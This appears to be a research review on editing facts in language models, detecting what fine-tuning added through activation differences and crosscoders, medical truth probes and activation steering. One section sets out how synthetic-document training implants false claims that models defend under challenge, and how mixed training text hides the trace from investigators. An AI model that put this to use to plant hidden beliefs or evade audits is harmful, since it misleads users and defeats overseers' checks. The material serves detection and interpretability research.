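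Chen and colleagues suggest that a bare answer gives the model too little to learn from. They instead have the model read a reference text and write an explanation of why the answer is right, which the editing method then inserts into the model. This improved performance by an average of 7.7% on the larger Llama model, 11.3% on the smaller one and 6.3% on Qwen. The explanations were mostly accurate, but the method needs a reliable reference text for every fact.

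Repeated editing was much more harmful. After 50 MEMIT edits in a row, both Llama models scored zero on TriviaQA and often produced strings of punctuation. With AlphaEdit, the larger model's score fell only from 51.9% to 48.4% after 100 edits. MEMIT had handled 10,000 facts in Meng and colleagues' test, but those facts were much shorter and were all inserted in one calculation. A hospital that corrects facts one at a time as guidelines change is closer to the case in which MEMIT failed. *MedREK* (2025) notes that medical editing methods mostly handle one fact at a time, and proposes retrieving corrections and supplying them through prompts instead.

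AlphaEdit also did more damage to knowledge related to the edited facts than to other knowledge. After 100 medical edits, the larger Llama model's accuracy fell by 9.5% on the medical subjects in MMLU and by 3.3% on the others. In Qwen, the medical score fell by 28.3%. Medical facts probably have more similar keys, and a sample of Wikipedia facts may not represent them well. Building the protected sample from specialist text is therefore worth trying when editing a specialist model with AlphaEdit, though this remains untested.

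### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact is

Chen and colleagues chose which layers to edit by comparing four groups in each model. In Llama 3.1 8B these were layers 4–8, 11–15, 18–22 and 25–29. Edits to 100 MedMCQA questions worked best in layers 4–8, with average scores between 0.43 and 0.58 depending on the type of text inserted. The same layers were best in the other two models, although deeper edits also worked fairly well in Qwen. The researchers conclude that medical knowledge is stored mainly in shallow layers, unlike general knowledge.

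The experiment supports using layers 4–8 for such edits, but it does not support the conclusion about storage. Early layers also work well for editing general facts, as with MEMIT's edits to layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, so they may simply be a good place to insert information. An edit there changes the subject's vector before attention copies it to the end of the prompt, while an edit in a late layer may come after attention has copied the old fact.

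In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers where causal tracing locates a fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each one at nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Even facts that tracing located in layers 16–20 were easy to change at layer 6.

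ROME succeeded at least 96% of the time in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But when the researchers repeated the test with other editors and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing still added no more than 3.2 percentage points, even though the choice of layer explained less of the variation (58.5% on average). They suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to.

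Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing agree on average, because both favour middle or early layers across many facts. Hase and colleagues showed that this agreement doesn't extend to individual facts. Even the average agreement doesn't hold in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in blanks. In one model, LLaDA, tracing and editing success followed almost the same pattern across layers, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing suggested.

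*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports on a different kind of edit. Changing just 16 attention heads made a model about as truthful as fine-tuning all of it did, but the experiment didn't support the idea that truthfulness was located in those heads. So successful edits in layers 4–8 don't show whether adaptation moves facts to other layers.

### Steering attention instead of changing weights

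In *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), Cao, Wang and Schütze examined what changes inside a model after an edit succeeds. They edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with four methods, including ROME and MEMIT, and measured how much each component added to the scores of the old and new answers. Attention in the middle and later layers did most to raise the new answer's score, while attention and MLP blocks together lowered the old answer's score.

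This edit is a useful test of such measurements because its location is known. ROME had changed an MLP matrix at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, but the new answer appeared mainly in the contributions of later attention layers. Keng and Sun's ranking of direct contributions would therefore have missed the edited matrix.

Their own editing method, MEGA, changes activations instead of weights.

1. Record activations on prompts that produce the old answer and on prompts that produce the desired one.
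2. Compress these vectors to 512 dimensions.
3. For a range of middle and late layers, learn a map, m(h) = Ah + b, that turns the first kind of activation into the second.
4. When a detector judges that a question concerns the edited fact, apply the map where attention's output joins the residual stream. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

On 120 CounterFact edits to Llama 2, MEGA succeeded 99% of the time, and 91% when the question was reworded. ROME's figures were 100% and 81%. MEGA was also much more robust when the prompt cast doubt on the new fact, scoring 100% in one such test, compared with 3% for ROME.

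The results are worse for facts that follow from the edit. If an edit changes a person's employer, the model should also change its answer about where that person's employer is based. On a set of 120 edits that tests such consequences, MEGA averaged 0.42 on Llama 2 and ROME 0.50. MEGA did better on one of the two kinds of combined question, 0.25 against 0.04, and worse on the other, 0.07 against 0.20. The researchers also report results for the best range of layers for each model and data set, which may overstate MEGA's performance. Some of those ranges cover more than half the network.

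MEGA does not change the model's weights, so a developer can withdraw a correction by switching the correction off. But the old fact remains in the weights, and anyone who runs the model without the extra map will get it. The map also depends on activations from one version of the model. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifts activations more than editing does, so the developer would probably have to refit the map and its detector after any further adaptation.

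## Tests of detection, belief and steering in adapted models

A hospital that uses a specialist model may not know what data the developer trained it on. If the base model is public, the hospital can compare the two models' activations to look for what the training added. The hospital may also want to know how firmly a particular claim is embedded in the model, and whether it can strengthen or weaken the model's knowledge at run time.

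Most experiments on detection and belief use narrow test models, which researchers train on a single topic or false claim so that they know what there is to find. The experiments on medical probes and steering use general chat models with no medical adaptation. Only three models in these studies are broadly adapted specialists. All three handle images and text, and one is biomedical.

### Traces on unrelated text

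Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow training changes how a model processes text about anything at all. They ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and computed

δⱼ = average of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(base)],

where hⱼ is the residual stream at the j-th token, halfway up the network. They used only the first five tokens of each sample. Averaging over so many unrelated texts removes most of what depends on any one of them and leaves the part of the change that is always there.

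Patchscope is one way to decode δ. The researchers give the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. They replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ, and the model's next-token predictions then tend to indicate what δ represents. For a model trained on false baking advice, the top predictions included "Culinary". Across the types of test model, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic.

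They also used δ to steer models, adding it at every position while the model answered an unrelated request. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to favour cats began to write about "cozy cat coffee".

To measure how much this reveals, GPT-5 acted as an investigator on 33 test models. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned from harmful advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The investigator saw the decoded tokens and the steered answers, and in some runs it could also send prompts to both models. A second model graded the investigator's description of the training from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 means the description has roughly the right topic, and a 4 requires much more detail.

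| What the investigator had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

(The 1% can't be a share of 33 models, so it may be a share of individual runs.)

The differences therefore reveal the topic of narrow training quite reliably, but reveal the specific claims much less often. An investigator might discover that a model was trained on cake recipes but be unable to tell which oven temperature was wrong.

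Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss on all of them. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the base model's. This raised the loss on the training documents, so the push had been helping with them. In two of the three models it also lowered the loss on ordinary web text, so there the push had been doing harm. The push resembles the common shift in Palit and colleagues' model of forgetting.

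### What happens when the training text is varied

If a shared topic causes the trace, more varied training text should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one web page for every ten documents made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the investigator's average grade stayed below 2 in every setting.

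In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of web text removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This effect was smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. For the models trained on harmful advice, adding ordinary conversations weakened the trace without hiding it completely, and most of the harmful behaviour remained.

The three broadly adapted specialists are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that other researchers had trained on questions about biomedical images, food or satellite images. The trace was almost absent in these models. An investigator with only the activation differences still did better than one with 50 prompts. But an investigator that had the differences and could also send five prompts did no better than those without the differences, and mostly recognised only that the training involved questions about images.

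The investigator caused some of this failure. It couldn't send images, so it often described one in words and asked both models about it, which revealed little. Minder and colleagues found by hand that the prompt "Tell me about this image", with no image attached, often made the specialist describe something from its field. A well-chosen question may therefore reveal more about a broadly adapted model than its activations do. The high success rates on narrow test models probably don't carry over to a medical model trained on a varied corpus.

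### Crosscoders and small changes

An average over thousands of texts can't show a change that appears only in certain contexts. A crosscoder looks for such changes by breaking the activations of two models into a shared list of features. Let a be an activation from the base model and b the matching one from the fine-tuned model. The crosscoder computes

z = TopK( ½ (E_base a + E_tuned b) ),

where the E matrices are learned and TopK keeps only the largest entries. It then rebuilds both activations from the same short list:

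â = D_base z and b̂ = D_tuned z.

Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching columns of the two D matrices are its directions in the two models. Both models use the feature if the columns are about equally long, but if one column's length is close to zero, only the other model uses it.

Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and this is a problem when the models differ only slightly. A feature for punctuation helps with nearly every text, while a feature for false baking advice helps with very few, so the common features take up the limited places in z. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the models:

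L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (D_tuned − D_base) z_Δ‖².

Here z_Δ leaves out the fifth of the features reserved for what the models share. To make the difference easier to see, the researchers also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and recorded both models' activations on all the answers.

The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten narrowly fine-tuned models with up to 9 billion weights. For each model, they examined the three features that seemed most specific to fine-tuning. A model counted as a success if steering with one of these features changed its behaviour in the expected way and the texts that most activated the feature were about the right subject. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, an earlier crosscoder with reserved shared features on six, and two simpler versions on four or five.

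Adding the baking feature to the base model changed its answers from denying to affirming that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. This shows that the feature encodes the claim, but not that the base model already contained it, because the added feature may have supplied the information.

Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a model and found no feature that stood out as belonging to either. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models have no differences to misread. A copy trained further on ordinary text would be a harder control.

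*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives a more general warning that the features a sparse autoencoder finds can change from one training run to the next. Massive activations are a few entries of the residual stream that grow far larger than the rest, often at the first token of a text. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, they made a single direction account for 70–99.9% of the variation in activations. A sparse autoencoder can build that direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run finds a different combination. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most harm had no counterpart in a second run.

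Crosscoders have the same problem. When Delisle and Tan trained them on activations from Pythia-1.4B, only 3–4% of the top 50 features recurred between runs. Removing the dominant direction beforehand raised this to 83–93%.

They didn't test Delta-Crosscoder, which may be less vulnerable because it ranks features by how much the two models differ, and a massive activation that fine-tuning doesn't change cancels out in b − a. But it still has to reconstruct the full activations, and Qwen2.5-7B, one of its test models, had the most dominant direction of the ten. An autoencoder for that model explained 99.96% of the total variation while missing a third of the variation outside that direction, so a good overall score is little evidence that the rest was captured. Training a second crosscoder from a different random start would show whether the same baking feature appears again.

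### Training on synthetic documents

Finding a claim in a model doesn't show how firmly the claim is established. A model might repeat a false oven temperature when asked directly, but use the right one when it writes a recipe. *Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), measures "belief depth", or how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. The main method it tests is synthetic document fine-tuning.

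1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
2. Have a language model plan different types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, then write and revise them.
3. Put the same short tag at the start of each document, and mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
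4. Train the model on the mixture by next-token prediction, using LoRA.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and implanted one claim at a time. The 24 false claims were of four kinds:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group
- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane
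- blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

The researchers compared document training with prompting and with AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method. For prompting, they used the most convincing of 20 prompts that present the claim as true. For AlphaEdit, they broke each description into single-sentence facts.

### Using and defending a false claim

The tests of generality use tasks that relate to a false claim but never mention it. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F, the tasks include writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. Models trained on documents and prompted models generally used the false claim in these tasks, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

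These results look much better than those of Dai and colleagues, whose models could recall new facts but rarely combine them. But these tests were easier, because the models could write out their reasoning and some answers may have come straight from the training documents, which described consequences of the claim. Document variety also mattered, since models trained on rewordings of the original description generalised less well.

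Slocum and colleagues then challenged the claims. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that agreed with the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model.

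Claims that contradict basic science were the most fragile. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. Elhelo and colleagues found evidence that a model can store one fact separately for different formats. This may help explain the inconsistency, since the training documents may have changed the answer to one kind of question but not another.

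Up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking also had no consistent effect in tests of six claims on Qwen3-32B. In one case the model wrote that 350°F was common advice but still answered 450°F.

### What probes reveal about implanted claims

The researchers also trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. After document training, the probe generally classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except when the implanted claim was among the most blatantly false. The results were much the same for prompted models, even though those models gave up the claim under pressure. A probe of this kind can therefore show what a model currently treats as true, but it is little help in measuring how firmly the model holds to it.

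A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted together and 20 more topics left alone. The researchers trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to separate true from false, then tested it on the remaining one. The probe still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the events after the training cutoff and three of the five earlier events. The most plausible claims were therefore the hardest to distinguish from real knowledge.

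Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe may detect an implanted claim even if the model treats the claim as true. The probe may be picking up some quirk of the synthetic documents, which used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages.

These results favour correcting a specialist model by retraining it on varied documents rather than by editing it, provided the correction is plausible and the developer can afford the extra training. They are less informative about single facts such as a drug dose, because AlphaEdit was designed for short statements but was used here on whole stories. They also don't show how firmly a model holds what it learned from an ordinary medical corpus, which may mention a given fact only a few times.

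Mixing the documents with an equal amount of web pages was enough to defeat the investigator in Minder and colleagues' experiments, though those used much smaller models. A false claim may therefore be deeply implanted and still leave little trace on unrelated text.

### Medical truth probes

A hospital could also train a probe to flag wrong medical answers as a model produces them. Du and colleagues found that a direction separating true statements from false ones survives general post-training. However, a useful monitor must also work on different kinds of question. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested this on four general chat models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

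The test used 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, each paired once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. Claude rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's wording, clinical notes and casual internet language. The models read each version and were asked whether the answer was medically correct. The probe used the activation at the last token of that question.

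The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained and tested on textbook prose averaged 0.775. The table shows how far the score fell when one condition changed.

| Change | Average fall |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New writing style | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA | 0.21 |

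Clinical notes were the hardest style for all four models. Training on a mixture of styles recovered 0.06 of the average loss in the three new styles. On 84 questions written by real patients, the probes scored 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 for Llama 3 8B, but only 0.61 and 0.54 for the two smaller Gemma models.

On MedMCQA, the scores of 0.52–0.60 were close to chance. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in MedQA's format, but the score barely changed (0.559 against 0.561). They conclude by elimination that the cause is probably how the exam's wrong answers were written. The models may also know fewer of the right answers, which would leave the probe less knowledge to detect. Testing the probe only on questions that each model answers correctly would help to separate these explanations.

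Even where the ranking is good, the scores are not reliable as probabilities. The probe's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 34 percentage points on average, and a standard correction reduced the gap to 13.5 points. The probes also tended to classify correct statements as false when they contained a negation.

The probes also do not clearly improve on asking the model a yes-or-no question. In the two larger models, comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" worked about as well as the probe. This comparison also needs only one pass through the network, which Mishra and colleagues count as an advantage of the probe. Anyone who wants to monitor a specialised medical model should therefore try the simple question first, and test either method on that model and on the kind of text it will process.

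### Steering without training

In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) report that steering alone raised the medical score of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small general chat model whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. If steering alone can do this, the model probably already held some of the medical knowledge.

They used 50 questions from each MMLU subject to find the dimensions with the largest average activations. From the same questions they computed a steering vector v, the average activation on questions the model got right minus the average on those it got wrong. They then applied

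new h = h + α (m ⊙ v),

where h is the residual stream, α sets the strength, and m is 1 for the selected dimensions and 0 for all others. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the unselected dimensions don't change.

This raised accuracy on 50 other questions about clinical knowledge by 12 percentage points, compared with 6 for adding the whole vector. Across all 57 subjects, the average gains were 3.1 and 1.5 points respectively. The method does not change the weights, but building the vector requires questions with known answers.

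Twelve points is a net gain of only six questions. Roh and colleagues also report the best result for each method over all the settings they tried. When they fixed the number of steered dimensions for every subject, the average gain fell to between 1.5 and 2.1 points. Among the other models, clinical knowledge scores rose by 14 points in OLMo-2-1B and Llama 3.1 8B but by 2 in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In Llama, whole-vector steering gained almost as much, 12 points, and neither method improved the scores on college medicine or professional medicine. Those scores should also have risen if steering had released medical knowledge in general.

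It is also unclear how specific the selected dimensions are to their subjects. The top dimension for high school biology is also the top one for mathematics, and its largest value by far occurs at the start-of-text marker, which is typical of a massive activation. Some evidence does suggest specialisation, since removing a subject's third-ranked dimension cut accuracy by 5.2 points, while removing another subject's third-ranked dimension cut it by 1.9.

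A vector built from 50 questions can't contain the answers to 50 different ones, so any real gain must come mainly from what the model already had. That fits the idea that adaptation often amplifies existing knowledge. But steering could also have made the model better at choosing an answer letter without making any medical fact easier to recall. A better test would be to choose the settings on separate questions, then check whether steering the base model produces the same open-ended answers that a medically specialised model gained through training.
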